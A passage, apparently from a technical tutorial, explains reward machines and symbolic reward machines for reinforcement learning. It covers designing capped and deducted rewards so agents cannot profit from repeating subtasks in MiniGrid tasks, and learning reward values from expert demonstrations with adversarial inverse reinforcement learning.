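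An agent can also build its own memory with a recurrent neural network instead of using a reward machine. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches when the labelling function sometimes makes mistakes. Agents that learned a machine from noisy events did about as well as agents with a hand-written machine, and better than agents with a recurrent network.

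There is less evidence from physical robots. In *Task-Oriented Grasping Using Reinforcement Learning with a Contextual Reward Machine*, Li, Zaman and colleagues (2025) trained a robot hand to pick up each object in a way that suits its use. Their method is also abbreviated to CRM, but it is unrelated to counterfactual experience. Their hand-written machine has one stage for approaching the object, one for grasping it, and three possible outcomes: success, a failed grasp, or an object knocked out of reach. Each stage has its own reward, and moving between stages brings a further reward or penalty.

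The machine also limits what the robot can do in each stage. During the approach, the robot can move its hand in three directions but can't move its fingers, which reduces the number of actions to explore and makes collisions less likely. In the grasping stage, it controls all five fingers and moves its hand in smaller steps. With PPO, the policy succeeded in 95% of 1,000 simulated tasks and, after transfer to a real robot, in 50 of 60. Li and colleagues report faster learning and a higher success rate than with earlier methods. Part of that gain may come from restricting the robot's actions, which an ordinary reward machine doesn't do.

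## What does a symbolic reward machine add?

Two formalisms share the name "symbolic reward machine" (SRM). Zhou and Li's SRM, introduced in 2022, lets a designer leave reward values blank and base rewards on anything that has happened so far in the episode. Krug and Neider's SRM, introduced in 2026, reads the environment state directly, so it needs no labelling function.

### Symbolic automata

Both versions borrow from symbolic automata. A classical finite-state machine reads symbols from a finite list, and its designer specifies a transition for each symbol in each state. This doesn't work if the input is a position in metres, because there are infinitely many positions. In a symbolic automaton, each transition has a condition, such as "at least 2 and less than 5", and applies to every input that meets it.

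*The power of symbolic automata and transducers* (D'Antoni and Veanes, 2017) explains that symbolic automata and transducers can read inputs from infinite sets, such as the rational numbers. Researchers have used them to verify programs that process lists and trees, and to prove that text encoders work correctly. *Active Learning of Symbolic Mealy Automata* (2025) studies symbolic automata that also produce an output on every transition. The 2026 SRM has nearly the same form, with rewards as the outputs.

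### The 2022 definition

Zhou and Li's machine has six parts, (Q, Ψ, R, δ, q₀, Acc):

- Q is a set of machine states, q₀ is the one at the start, and Acc contains the accepting states, which mark a finished task.
- Ψ is a set of guards. Each guard is a function ψ: (S × A)* → {true, false}.
- R is a set of reward terms. Each term is a function r: (S × A)* → ℝ.
- δ is a set of rules of the form (q, ψ, r, q′).

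The set (S × A)* contains all finite sequences of state-action pairs, so guards and reward terms take the whole trajectory so far as input. If the machine is in state q and the guard ψ is true of the trajectory τ, the machine moves to q′ and outputs the reward r(τ) for the latest step. If no guard is true, it stays in q and outputs a fixed reward, such as zero. The machine is deterministic if at most one guard is true at a time.

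A guard or reward term can also contain holes (written ?₁, ?₂ and so on), which are numbers that the designer leaves blank. The designer often knows how two rewards should compare without knowing how large either should be, and can express this knowledge as a symbolic constraint, a condition that mentions only holes. In DoorKey, for example, one constraint requires the reward for picking up the key and the penalty for dropping it to add up to zero or less. Zhou and Li infer the values of the holes from expert demonstrations, and these values must satisfy the constraints.

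### The 2026 definition

Krug and Neider's machine has five parts, (L, Q, q₀, δ, σ):

- L is a logic, which supplies a set Ψ of formulas about the environment state.
- Q is a finite set of machine states, and q₀ is the one at the start.
- δ is a set of transitions (p, φ, q), where the formula φ is the guard for moving from p to q.
- σ gives each transition its reward, a fixed number that depends on p and φ.

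After each step, the machine checks which guard the new environment state satisfies, follows that guard's arrow and gives the reward. The guards are formulas of linear real arithmetic. They can compare weighted sums of variables with fixed numbers, as in x + 2y < 10, and combine such comparisons with "and", "or" and "not". They can't multiply two variables, so a guard can describe a rectangle exactly but not a circle.

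Krug and Neider also require every machine to be deterministic and complete. A machine is deterministic if no environment state satisfies two guards that lead from the same machine state to different ones. It is complete if every environment state satisfies at least one guard in each machine state. The guards x < 6 and x ≥ 5 violate determinism because both hold at 5.5, while x < 5 and x > 5 violate completeness because neither holds at 5. A program can find both kinds of mistake before training starts, because an algorithm can decide whether a given formula in this logic can be true.

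### One transition, written three ways

In the coffee task, the robot earns its reward on the arrow from u₁, the state where it has coffee, to the end. Suppose the office is the tile at x = 9, y = 4, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps.

| Formalism | Guard | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reward machine | office ∧ ¬decoration | 1 |
| 2022 SRM | reaches_office(τ) ∧ ¬breaks_decoration(τ) | ?₁ − ?₂ × steps(τ) |
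| 2026 SRM | x = 9 ∧ y = 4 | 1 |

The reward machine needs a labelling function that returns "office" when the robot stands on the right tile. The 2026 SRM tests the robot's coordinates itself. Its guard for the office doesn't mention decorations because the office tile has none. But another arrow must list the coordinates of every decoration, and a third must cover all the remaining tiles. On a continuous floor, the office guard would become 9 ≤ x < 10 ∧ 4 ≤ y < 5.

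The 2022 SRM could pay a fixed 1 as well. The version in the table pays less for a late delivery, with steps(τ) counting the steps so far. A suitable symbolic constraint is

?₂ ≥ 0 and ?₁ − 100 × ?₂ > 0

The values 1 and 0.005 satisfy it, and the robot then earns 0.9 for a delivery on step 20 and 0.5 on step 100. With 1 and 0.02, which violate it, a delivery on step 100 would earn the robot −1, so the robot would do better never to deliver. An ordinary reward machine could reproduce this reward only by recording the step count in its states, which would take about 200 states instead of two.

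### Who does the labelling?

Krug and Neider object to labelling functions because standard environments don't come with them. Someone has to write one, and it must be general enough for many tasks in the environment yet specific enough for the task at hand. Even a simple reward for reaching a particular tile needs an event for that tile.

A symbolic reward machine gains nothing else from dropping the labelling function. We can turn it into an ordinary reward machine by replacing each formula with a label and adding a labelling function that returns the label whenever the formula is true. QSRM, the learning algorithm for a symbolic reward machine that the designer supplies, then makes the same updates as QRM. In the experiments, the two methods performed identically when they started from the same random seed. Both reached the best possible score in the grid version of the office. In the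 continuous environments, their neural-network versions did well but fell short of the optimum. Q-learning without a machine did worse, as did a DQN agent that could see the last 100 states.

The inputs in those experiments were short lists of numbers. The robot's state was its position. In another task, a car had to climb a mountain on its right, return to the valley and nearly stop, then climb a mountain on its left. A guard for the second stage only has to limit the car's position and velocity.

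Guards on raw observations quickly become hard to write. In DoorKey, the agent sees 49 tiles and the door can appear on any of them, so the guard "an open door is in view" needs a clause for each tile. If the input is a camera image, a designer can hardly write a formula over thousands of pixel values that recognises a door. It would be more practical to use a trained detector, which is a labelling function.

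The 2022 SRM also has no separate labelling function, but this saves little work because someone still has to program the predicates its guards use, such as "reaches the goal".

### Counting and guarantees

The 2022 SRM can count, so for the robot that must make as many coffees as it collected letters, the guard can compare the two counts, however large they are. The 2026 SRM has finitely many states, its guards read only the current environment state, and its rewards are fixed, so it fails on this task for the same reason as an ordinary reward machine, unless the environment state happens to include the counts. It also can't read the agent's actions. For the task of pressing one red and one blue button, the environment state would have to show which button the agent had just pressed.

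For the 2026 SRM, Krug and Neider use the product construction to prove that tabular QSRM converges to an optimal policy under the same conditions as Q-learning.

Zhou and Li also define a product, but each of its states contains the entire trajectory so far. A robot with four actions has about a trillion possible action sequences over 20 steps. No agent can try every action in each of those histories often enough for the convergence theorem to help. Zhou and Li also note that their machine is a symbolic transducer, a symbolic automaton with outputs, only under stricter conditions. Without those conditions, it loses properties such as decidability.

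A designer can recover some of this by using the trajectory sparingly. In the coffee example, the reward depends on the past only through the machine state and the step count. If the agent sees both, an office with 100 tiles, two machine states, 100 possible step counts and four actions needs a Q-table of 100 × 2 × 100 × 4 = 80,000 entries. That is 100 times as many as before, but the table is finite, and the convergence guarantee applies again.

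### What the agent sees

In both QSRM and QRM, the agent always has access to the machine state. In Zhou and Li's setting, the machine tracks progress on the task, but the agent observes only the environment. Rewards can then appear random given what the agent observes, as they could in RMLGym, so the agent may need its own memory to predict them.

Zhou and Li therefore trained neural networks with and without memory, and reported whichever kind did better on each task. The networks without memory sometimes did better, probably because the agent can often see what stage the task has reached. An agent that sees an open door in DoorKey doesn't need to remember opening it. The coffee robot has no such clue if it observes only its position.

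Donnelly and colleagues tested a related kind of machine and found that agents learned history-dependent tasks more effectively when they could see the machine's state. Hiding the state has one practical advantage, which is that the trained agent can work without the machine. An agent whose policy depends on the state needs the machine, and any labelling function, for as long as it operates.

### Is the 2022 machine needed at all?

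Krug and Neider argue that Zhou and Li's definition is too permissive. If a reward term can be any function of the trajectory, the designer in theory doesn't need a machine. For any deterministic 2022 SRM, a function f(τ) can run the machine on the trajectory τ and return the last reward. A new machine with a single state, a guard that is always true and f as the reward term then gives exactly the same rewards. The same construction works for any reward that a program can compute from the past, so the definition rules out almost nothing.

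This is correct about expressive power, but a designer uses the machine for other reasons. Its states and guards show a reader which stages the designer had in mind, and they leave so few numbers to learn that a person can read them all and question any that look wrong. Zhou and Li's machine for DoorKey has five holes, and the one for their hardest task, a maze with locked doors, keys inside boxes and balls blocking the way, has 12. The neural network they use to represent a reward function has more than 10,000 weights in two of its layers alone.

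The reply works better when more of the reward is in the machine's states. The DoorKey machine has separate states for before and after the agent unlocks the door, so its diagram shows the stages of the task. The maze machine has only three states: the start, "after seeing the target" and the end. Most of its logic is in the guards and reward terms, which a reader has to check as ordinary code.

Krug and Neider also complain that the user has to design the 2022 machine's structure and holes for each task. They offer a way to learn the whole machine from experience, although QSRM still needs the designer to supply one.

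### Other extensions

Several other extensions give reward machines more memory or richer conditions. The counting reward automata of Bester and colleagues add counters, and each transition can check whether a counter is zero. With two counters, such a machine can in principle carry out any computation. However, the agent's Q-table still grows with the counter values.

Varricchione and colleagues add a stack, a pile of symbols that the machine can change only at the top. This suits the robot that has to leave a maze by the route it took in. On the way to the treasure, the machine adds each direction to the stack. On the way back, it compares each move with the top symbol and removes that symbol if the move reverses it. There are as many possible stacks as routes, but the robot needs to see only the top symbol, which has five possible values, the four directions and nothing. In mazes of 10×10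 and 20×20 tiles, agents that saw only the top symbol learned the task, while agents that saw the whole stack did not. In other tasks the top symbol isn't enough to choose the best action, so the designer has to decide how much of the stack to show.

First-order reward machines change the guards instead. *FORM* (Ardon, Parac and colleagues, 2025) allows guards such as "the agent has visited every yellow checkpoint". For ten yellow checkpoints that can be visited in any order, an ordinary reward machine needs 1,024 states, one for each set of checkpoints visited so far, while a first-order machine needs only one. However, the first-order machine has to store the same information outside the state, in a list of what the agent has observed since entering it. It also needs a labelling function, as an ordinary reward machine does.

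Donnelly and colleagues' machines can store values from earlier events. In one example, an agent that moves north by some distance must then move south by the same distance. Because the distance can be any number, the machine may have infinitely many states. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) instead deals with noisy rewards, which an ordinary reward machine can't represent.

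Levina and colleagues let the reward depend on the distance to a target. Their agents learned faster in a grid world, but one version of the machine can encourage wandering. It pays r whenever the agent gets closer to a target and R when the agent arrives. Suppose there are two targets in opposite corners, so that every move brings the agent closer to one of them. By going back and forth forever, the agent can collect a return of r / (1 − γ). The shortest path is guaranteed to remain the best only if

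r < R (1 − γ)

With R = 1, the reward for getting closer must stay below 0.1 at gamma 0.9, and below 0.01 at gamma 0.99.

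## How can a designer write a reward that does not pay for repeating a subtask?

Even a small reward can outweigh the reward for reaching the goal if the agent can collect it repeatedly. Wang and colleagues describe a DoorKey reward, written by a language model, that gave 0.02 for every step forward, so fifty steps earned about as much as reaching the goal. The agent learned to walk in circles and solved the task in about 5% of episodes.

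Zhou and Li instead use symbolic reward machines that count what the agent has done and stop rewarding a subtask once its rewards reach a limit, so each reward can be large enough to guide the agent. They developed three versions, one each for the KeyCorridor, DoorKey and ObstructedMaze test tasks.

### Opening doors in KeyCorridor

KeyCorridor is a MiniGrid task in which the agent has to fetch a blue object from a locked room. The key is in another room, behind one of several unlocked doors. In slides about the work, Zhou and Li give the steps in order:

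1. Open doors to search for the key.
2. Pick up the key.
3. Unlock the locked door.
4. Drop the key.
5. Pick up the target.

The agent has to drop the key because it can carry only one object at a time. By default it gets a reward only for the last step. According to the slides, standard algorithms fail to solve the task with this reward, and two methods that add exploration bonuses can't solve it efficiently.

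Extra rewards written by hand don't always help much either. On a smaller version of KeyCorridor, Wang and colleagues' agents succeeded in 11.7% of episodes with the default reward and 29.2% with a hand-written reward that had hand-tuned bonuses. Agents trained with a reward that a language model wrote and revised succeeded in 86.7%, although the results varied widely between runs.

Zhou and Li's machine has three states before the end of the task: "before finding key", "before unlocking" and "after unlocking". It has eight holes, one for each event that can earn a reward or a penalty:

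| Hole | Event | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| ?₁ | Picking up the target | Reward |
| ?₂ | Picking up the key | Reward |
| ?₃ | Dropping the key after unlocking the door | Reward |
| ?₄ | Unlocking the door | Reward |
| ?₅ | Opening a door | Reward |
| ?₆ | Dropping the key before unlocking the door | Penalty |
| ?₇ | Picking up the key again after unlocking the door | Penalty |
| ?₈ | Closing a door | Penalty |

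Door openings are the hardest event to choose a reward for. The agent has to open at least one door to find the key, but the designer doesn't know which one because the layout changes between instances. If the designer rewards every opening, the agent may keep looking for doors to open instead of finishing the task, but if the designer penalizes every opening, an untrained agent learns to avoid doors and never finds the key. The designer could work out the best route and reward only the doors on it, but Zhou and Li reject this as cumbersome and useless for other layouts.

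### Paying part of the key's reward in advance

Their solution treats the reward for opening a door as an advance on the reward for finding the key. Let n be the number of times the agent has opened a door so far, including the current opening. In the state "before finding key", an opening earns ?₅ only if

?₂ − n × (?₅ − ?₈) > 0

Otherwise it earns nothing. When the agent picks up the key, the machine deducts the advances and pays

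?₂ − m × ?₅

where m is the number of openings that earned a reward. (The paper's appendix prints ?₃ in place of ?₅ here. But ?₃ is the reward for dropping a used key, and the accompanying text says that the machine subtracts what the agent has earned by opening doors, so ?₅ must be meant.)

Suppose that opening a door earns 0.1, closing one costs 0.1, and the key is worth 1. The guard becomes 1 − 0.2n > 0. An agent that opens five doors before it finds the key then earns the following:

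| Event | Value of 1 − 0.2n | Reward | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| First opening | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Second opening | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Third opening | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Fourth opening | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Fifth opening | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Picking up the key | | 1 − 4 × 0.1 = 0.6 | 1.0 |

An agent that finds the key behind the first door earns 0.1 and then 0.9, which also adds up to 1.0. Before discounting, the total for this stage is always ?₂, however many doors the agent opens. With the cap but no deduction, this agent would earn 1.1 and the previous one 1.4, so an agent would earn more by opening unnecessary doors.

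Opening and closing the same door repeatedly doesn't increase the agent's total reward either. An agent that opens one door four times has to close it three times in between, so it earns 0.4 − 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.7 by the time it gets the key. *Programmatic Reward Design by Example* (Zhou and Li, 2021) presented an earlier version of the idea, with rewards written as short programs instead of machines. As a further safeguard, its program for KeyCorridor kept a list of the doors the agent had already opened, so that it could reward the agent only for opening new ones.

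The guard on door openings includes the closing penalty ?₈ because Zhou and Li want finding the key to be worth more than opening doors, even for an agent that has wasted time. An agent that closes doors n times and then picks up the key should earn at least as much as one that opens doors n times and stops there. In the example, including ?₈ also keeps a good part of the reward on the key. Without it, the guard would be 1 − 0.1n > 0, so the machine would reward nine openings and the key would then earn only 0.1.

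The values of the holes determine how many door openings the machine rewards. A designer might want to reward more openings if there are more than four doors to search. With 0.05 for opening a door and −0.05 for closing one, the machine rewards nine openings, though each reward is a weaker hint to the agent.

After the agent picks up the key, the machine applies the same rule to the next stage, but with a new counter and the reward for unlocking the door instead of the reward for the key. Door openings before and after the key must be treated separately because, as the 2021 paper explains, the agent may have to try many doors to find the key but may already have seen the locked door during that search.

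### What discounting changes

With a discount factor, the advance and the deduction no longer cancel exactly, because the deduction comes later and is discounted more. Zhou and Li use a gamma of 0.99 in their experiments. If the agent opens a door 20 steps before it picks up the key, the advance is worth 0.1 when the door opens, and the deduction is worth 0.1 × 0.99²⁰, or about 0.082, so the agent gains about 0.018.

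This leaves a slight incentive to open unnecessary doors. Suppose the agent knows the key is 20 steps away and has not opened any doors. Going straight to the key gives a return of 0.99²⁰, or about 0.818. If the agent can open a nearby door immediately and this delays the key by two steps, the return is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.99²², or about 0.821. If the delay is three steps, the return falls to 0.814, so going straight to the key is better. A detour also delays the rewards for unlocking the door and picking up the target, which makes it even less attractive. The cap also limits the agent to four advances.

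A designer could remove this incentive by increasing each deduction to offset the discounting since the opening. In the example, the machine would deduct 0.1 / 0.99²⁰, or about 0.122, instead of 0.1. The 2022 SRM allows this because its reward terms can depend on the whole trajectory, including how long ago each opening was.

Even with interest, the scheme differs from potential-based shaping when the episode ends before the agent finds the key. The agent then keeps its advances, which can total up to 0.4, whereas potential-based shaping would take them back at the end of the episode. The designer may accept this, since an agent that searched four rooms has made more progress than one that stood still, but the theorem no longer guarantees that the best policy stays the same.

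### The constraints on the values

For the scheme to work, the values in the holes have to fit together. Zhou and Li state nine symbolic constraints for KeyCorridor:

| Constraint | In plain words |
|---|---|
| ?₂, ?₃, …, ?₈ ≤ ?₁ | No event earns more than picking up the target. |
| ?₂ ≥ 0 | Picking up the key never costs anything. |
| ?₃ ≥ 0 | Dropping the key after use never costs anything. |
| ?₄ ≥ 0 | Unlocking the door never costs anything. |
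| ?₅ ≥ 0 | Opening a door never costs anything. |
| ?₈ ≤ 0 | Closing a door never earns anything. |
| ?₅ − ?₈ ≤ ?₂ | The key is worth at least the reward for opening a door plus the penalty for closing one. |
| ?₂ + ?₆ ≤ 0 | Picking up the key and dropping it unused gains nothing overall. |
| ?₃ + ?₇ ≤ 0 | Dropping the used key and picking it up again gains nothing overall. |

The last two rule out loops without counting, because each cycle adds up to zero or less. If the two values cancel exactly, discounting still leaves a small gain, as it did with the penalty for closing a door. The constraint ?₅ − ?₈ ≤ ?₂ belongs with the guard. If the left side equals or exceeds the right, the guard fails at the first opening and the agent never gets an advance.

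These constraints exclude some bad rewards but don't identify a good one. Setting every hole to zero satisfies all nine. So does a reward of 1 for the target and zero for everything else, which is the sparse reward the machine was supposed to improve on. The designer still needs a way to choose the numbers, and Zhou and Li's main proposal is to learn them from demonstrations.

### A comparison with hand-set values

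To motivate that proposal, Zhou and Li first tried values chosen by hand. They trained agents on the 7×7 KeyCorridor with an ordinary reward machine and with an SRM that added counters to it, using the same values in both. The table lists these values by event, along with a revised set that they tried only in the SRM. (The paper numbers the two holes for dropping the key differently in this example and in its appendix.)

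| Event | First values | Revised values |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up the target | 1 | 1 |
| Unlocking the door | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Opening a door | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Picking up the key | 0 | 0.1 |
| Dropping the key after use | 0.1 | 0 |
| Closing a door | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Picking up the used key again | −0.1 | −0.1 |

After 5 million steps, agents trained with the reward machine had learned nothing useful, as measured by the default reward. Agents trained with the SRM and the same values did better, and the revised values improved the results further. Values learned from demonstrations gave the best results.

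The comparison shows that small changes to the values can have a large effect. Why the SRM did better than the reward machine is less clear. Neither set of values satisfies ?₅ − ?₈ ≤ ?₂, because the left side is 0.2 and the key is worth 0 or 0.1. If the SRM used the guard given in the appendix, it gave no reward for a door that the agent opened before finding the key. Its advantage would then have come at least partly from withholding rewards for doors rather than using them to guide the search.

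The comparison also doesn't show that an ordinary reward machine can't do the job. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that these machines can't count without limit, but a capped reward only requires counting up to the cap. In the example with four rewarded openings, a designer could replace "before finding key" with five states, for zero to four openings. In each of the first four states, an opening would give a reward of 0.1 and move the machine to the next state. In the fifth, an opening would give nothing. The arrows for picking up the key from these five states would give 1, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, in order.

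The SRM is more practical when the values are still unknown. The number of rewarded openings depends on ?₂, ?₅ and ?₈, so an ordinary machine would need a different number of states for each set of values, and the designer would have to redraw it after every change. In the SRM, the same guard works for every set. Other extensions can also avoid the extra states. For example, a single counter in the counting reward automata of Bester and colleagues could start at four, drop by one at each rewarded opening and stop the rewards at zero. The machines of Donnelly and colleagues could keep the count in a variable.

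### Limiting a penalty in DoorKey

In DoorKey, Zhou and Li use a counter to limit a penalty instead of a reward. The machine has two states before the end, "before unlocking" and "after unlocking", and five holes: ?₁ for reaching the goal, ?₂ for unlocking the door, ?₃ for closing it, ?₄ for picking up the key and ?₅ for dropping the key unused.

Closing the door is a wasted action, so it seems reasonable to penalise it. But an untrained agent acts almost at random and may close the door many times. If the penalties add up to more than the reward for unlocking, the agent may learn to stay away from the door, much as the agents on MysteryPath learned not to leave the safe tiles. The machine therefore charges the penalty only while

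?₂ + n × ?₃ > 0

where n is the number of times the agent has closed the door. With 0.5 for unlocking and −0.1 for closing, the first four closings cost 0.1 each and any further ones cost nothing. An agent that unlocks the door always keeps at least 0.1, before discounting. Without the limit, ten closings would leave it with −0.5.

Removing the penalty after four closings doesn't bring back the endless loop from the earlier door example, where every opening earned a reward. Here the agent earns a reward only for unlocking the door, and a MiniGrid door stays unlocked when it closes. Opening it again earns nothing, so an agent that keeps opening and closing the door only delays the goal.

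Similarly, the machine penalizes the agent for dropping the key only while the door is still locked, because the agent doesn't need the key after that. The penalty must at least cancel the reward for picking up the key (?₄ + ?₅ ≤ 0). Three other constraints require that nothing is rewarded more than reaching the goal, that only reaching the goal may be rewarded more than unlocking the door, and that closing the door is never rewarded.

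A fifth constraint seems to contain a sign error. Both papers print it as ?₂ + ?₃ ≤ 0 and describe it as keeping the penalty for closing the door mild, but that description fits ?₂ + ?₃ ≥ 0. As printed, the constraint makes the penalty for a single closing at least as large as the reward for unlocking. The guard would then fail at the first closing, and the agent would never receive the penalty. If Zhou and Li's code enforced the printed version, the DoorKey agents in their experiments could close the door without penalty, which would have done little harm for the reason just given. A reader can find the mistake only by checking the constraint against the guard, because each looks plausible alone.

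### Changing past rewards in ObstructedMaze

ObstructedMaze is the hardest of the three tasks. The agent has to pick up a blue ball in a locked room. The keys are inside grey boxes, and a green ball blocks each locked door. To get through a door, the agent typically has to pick up the green ball, put it down somewhere else, open the right box, take the key and unlock the door.

Until the agent sees the target, the machine treats each unlocked door as a milestone. Between milestones, it rewards five smaller events: opening a box, picking up a ball, picking up a key, dropping a ball and dropping a key. A guard like the one in KeyCorridor limits these rewards. With a reward of 1 for unlocking, 0.1 for each smaller event and a penalty of 0.1 for a useless move, the agent can earn rewards for four smaller events. The counters reset each time it unlocks a door. A symbolic constraint also requires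 the reward for unlocking to be at least the sum of the rewards for the five smaller events.

The agent may still earn rewards for the wrong things. Suppose it opens three boxes and finds the key in the third. When it opens the first two, neither the agent nor the machine can tell from the trajectory so far whether this will help. Zhou and Li therefore let the machine revise its rewards afterwards. When the agent unlocks a door, the machine goes back through the agent's stored experience to the previous unlocking and sets the rewards for all the smaller events to zero. It then gives rewards again for four steps that contributed to the success:

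- opening the box that contained the key for this door
- picking up the ball that blocked this door, for the last time
- picking up the key for this door, for the last time
- dropping a ball, for the last time

In the example, the agent ends up with no reward for opening the first two boxes. If it picked up the right key, dropped it and picked it up again, only the last pickup counts. By the time the door is open, repeating a step has therefore earned the agent nothing extra.

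This goes beyond Zhou and Li's definition of an SRM, in which the machine outputs a reward for the latest step only. It also requires more of the designer, whose code must identify which box held which key, where each ball was and which door it blocked, and must have access to the agent's training data.

Zhou and Li also designed two simpler machines that never revise past rewards. In one of them, once the agent's total reward for opening and unlocking doors exceeds ?₂, the reward for finding the target, the agent earns nothing more for exploring. This limit stops the agent from collecting rewards indefinitely, but in a maze with many doors the agent may reach it long before it sees the target.

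The machine that revises past rewards gave the best results in a two-room maze, but agents trained with either of the simpler machines did better in a nine-room maze. Zhou and Li suggest that the revisions made the reward too sparse to learn from in the larger maze.

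## Can the reward values be learned from demonstrations?

The symbolic constraints for KeyCorridor still allow useless values, such as zero for every event. Zhou and Li's algorithm therefore uses recordings of an expert doing the task, along with the constraints, to fill the holes in a symbolic reward machine. A designer can usually pick up the key, unlock the door and fetch the target, even without being able to say how much picking up the key should be worth.

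### From behaviour back to reward

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means inferring a reward function from an expert's behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and looks for a good policy. IRL starts from demonstrations, which are trajectories that the expert has produced, and looks for a reward that would explain them. In the classic formulation, which Zhou and Li adopt, a reward explains the expert's policy π_E if no other policy has a higher value under it:

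J(π_E) ≥ J(π) for every policy π

This condition rules out the faulty reward of 0.1 per door opening, because an expert maximizing that reward would have stayed at the door. Opening and closing the door forever earns about 5.0, counted from the first opening, while walking to the goal in 20 steps earns at most about 0.93.

Too many rewards satisfy the condition. A reward of zero everywhere does, because every policy then has the same value. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) distinguishes two kinds of ambiguity: many policies are consistent with a handful of demonstrations, and many rewards are consistent with any one policy. A common approach, maximum-entropy IRL, deals with the first by assuming that the probability of a trajectory grows exponentially with its return. In a deterministic environment, a trajectory with a return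 of 3 is then about 2.7 times as likely as one with a return of 2. Under this assumption, a reward of zero everywhere explains the demonstrations badly, because it predicts that the expert acts at random.

The second ambiguity remains, because potential-based shaping changes the reward without changing the best policy. Demonstrations alone can't reveal whether the expert's reward was shaped, and this matters if the environment changes later. In the three-tile corridor from the Q-learning example, an algorithm might infer that pressing "forward" earns 0 and pressing "back" earns about −0.02. This is the original reward shaped by the true values, and it explains an expert who always walks forward. If someone then swaps the two controls, an agent trained on the original reward learns to press "back" and reaches the goal, but an agent trained on the inferred reward keeps pressing "forward" and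 stays at the wrong end of the corridor.

Fu and colleagues prove that a reward can remain valid under every such change only if it depends on the state alone. Their method learns such a reward and uses a separate term to capture the shaping.

### Telling the expert from the agent

Many recent IRL methods are adversarial. They train a discriminator, a function D that looks at a state and an action and estimates the probability that the step came from the expert. At the same time, they train the agent to produce steps that the discriminator mistakes for the expert's. The discriminator's objective is to maximise

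J_adv = E_expert[ Σ log D(s, a) ] + E_agent[ Σ log (1 − D(s, a)) ]

Here E_expert[…] averages over the expert's trajectories, E_agent[…] averages over the agent's, and Σ sums over the steps of a trajectory. The first part is high if D is close to 1 on the expert's steps, and the second is high if D is close to 0 on the agent's.

The best-known method of this type is generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). It is good at copying behaviour, but it doesn't produce a reward that anyone can reuse. Once the agent behaves exactly like the expert, the best discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere. To recover a reward, Fu and colleagues use a discriminator with a particular form:

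D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / ( exp f(s, a) + π_A(a | s) )

In this formula, f is a neural network that assigns a number to each step, and π_A(a | s) is the probability that the agent's current policy takes action a in state s. With enough data, training leads to f = log π_E, the logarithm of the probability that the expert takes the action. Suppose that in some state the expert goes forward with probability 0.9 and the agent with probability 0.5. For a forward step, D is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5), or about 0.64. For another action that the expert takes with probability 0.1 and the agent with probability 0.5, D is about 0.17. When the two policies match, D is 0.5, but f still reflects the expert's preferences and can serve as a reward.

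A related method, GAN-GCL, applies the same formula to whole trajectories instead of single steps. Fu and colleagues found that it learned very poorly, because estimates based on whole trajectories vary too much. Zhou and Li use both GAIL and GAN-GCL as baselines.

### Holes in a reward program

Zhou and Li first combined adversarial IRL with a designer's knowledge in *Programmatic Reward Design by Example*, where the holes are in a short program instead of a reward machine. The idea comes from program synthesis, where a programmer writes a sketch of a program and a computer completes it.

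Zhou and Li explain why the designer can't choose good reward values from the structure of the task alone. Suppose a task has a start A, an end B and an optional stage C. Going straight from A to B succeeds with probability 0.01, going from A to C with probability 0.5, and going from C to B with probability 0.01. The route through C then succeeds with probability 0.005, half that of the direct route. A designer who sees only a diagram of the task might reward reaching C as progress, and the agent could waste much of its training on the detour, whereas an expert's demonstrations would mostly skip C.

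The 2021 algorithm fills the holes by searching for a program whose high-scoring trajectories the discriminator would misclassify as the expert's. It can't generate those trajectories directly, so it reweights the ones the agent has already produced. The 2022 algorithm, for symbolic reward machines, replaces this search with a simpler fitting step.

### A neural reward between the machine and the discriminator

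According to Zhou and Li, using the machine itself as f in the discriminator and improving the holes by gradient descent is impractical for two reasons. Gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, calculates how a tiny change in each number would affect the objective and moves every number a little in the better direction.

The machine's output can jump when a hole changes slightly, because holes appear in guards as well as in rewards. In KeyCorridor, opening a door for the nth time before finding the key earns ?₅ only if ?₂ − n × (?₅ − ?₈) > 0. Let ?₂ be 1 and ?₈ be −0.1. If ?₅ is 0.099, the left side of the inequality is 0.005 at the fifth opening, so the agent earns 0.099. If ?₅ is 0.101, the left side is −0.005, and the agent earns nothing. A gradient taken on one side of the jump doesn't reflect the output on the other side.

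The machine also needs the whole trajectory to compute a reward, because its guards count past events. But gradient descent usually uses small random batches of separate steps.

Zhou and Li avoid both problems by placing a neural reward f between the machine and the discriminator. The discriminator uses f, which is easy to train, and a separate step fits the machine's values to f. This step uses a sampler, q, a small neural network that describes a normal distribution over values for the holes. It outputs a mean and a variance for each hole, so the KeyCorridor machine, with eight holes, has eight of each. The means are the most likely values, and the variances set how widely the algorithm searches around them.

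Let h be a set of values drawn from q, and let l be the machine with those values filled in. The term that ties the machine to the neural reward is, up to a constant factor,

J_soft(q, f) = E[ Σ ( l_t − f_t )² ]

where l_t is the machine's reward at step t and f_t is the neural reward for the same step. The average runs over values drawn from q and over trajectories from both the expert and the agent. J_soft is small if the machine and the neural reward agree.

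To reduce this error, the algorithm draws 16 sets of values, measures the error of each and makes sets with low errors more likely in future. (Formally, it multiplies each error by the gradient of log q for that set.) This requires only the errors, so the jumps in the machine's output don't matter. To save computing time, the algorithm runs the slow parts of the machine, such as the counters, once per trajectory with the holes still blank, then inserts each of the 16 sets into the result.

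A last term, J_con, penalises values that break the symbolic constraints. The algorithm rewrites each constraint as u(h) ≤ 0. For example, "picking up the key and dropping it unused gains nothing" becomes ?₂ + ?₆ ≤ 0. The penalty for one constraint is

−log( 1 − σ( max(0, u(h)) ) )

where σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the values satisfy the constraint, the penalty stays at its minimum and has no effect on training. If they violate it, the penalty grows with the size of the violation. The algorithm checks only the means of q, not every set that it draws, but those means are the values that the agent trains on.

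### The Bayesian derivation

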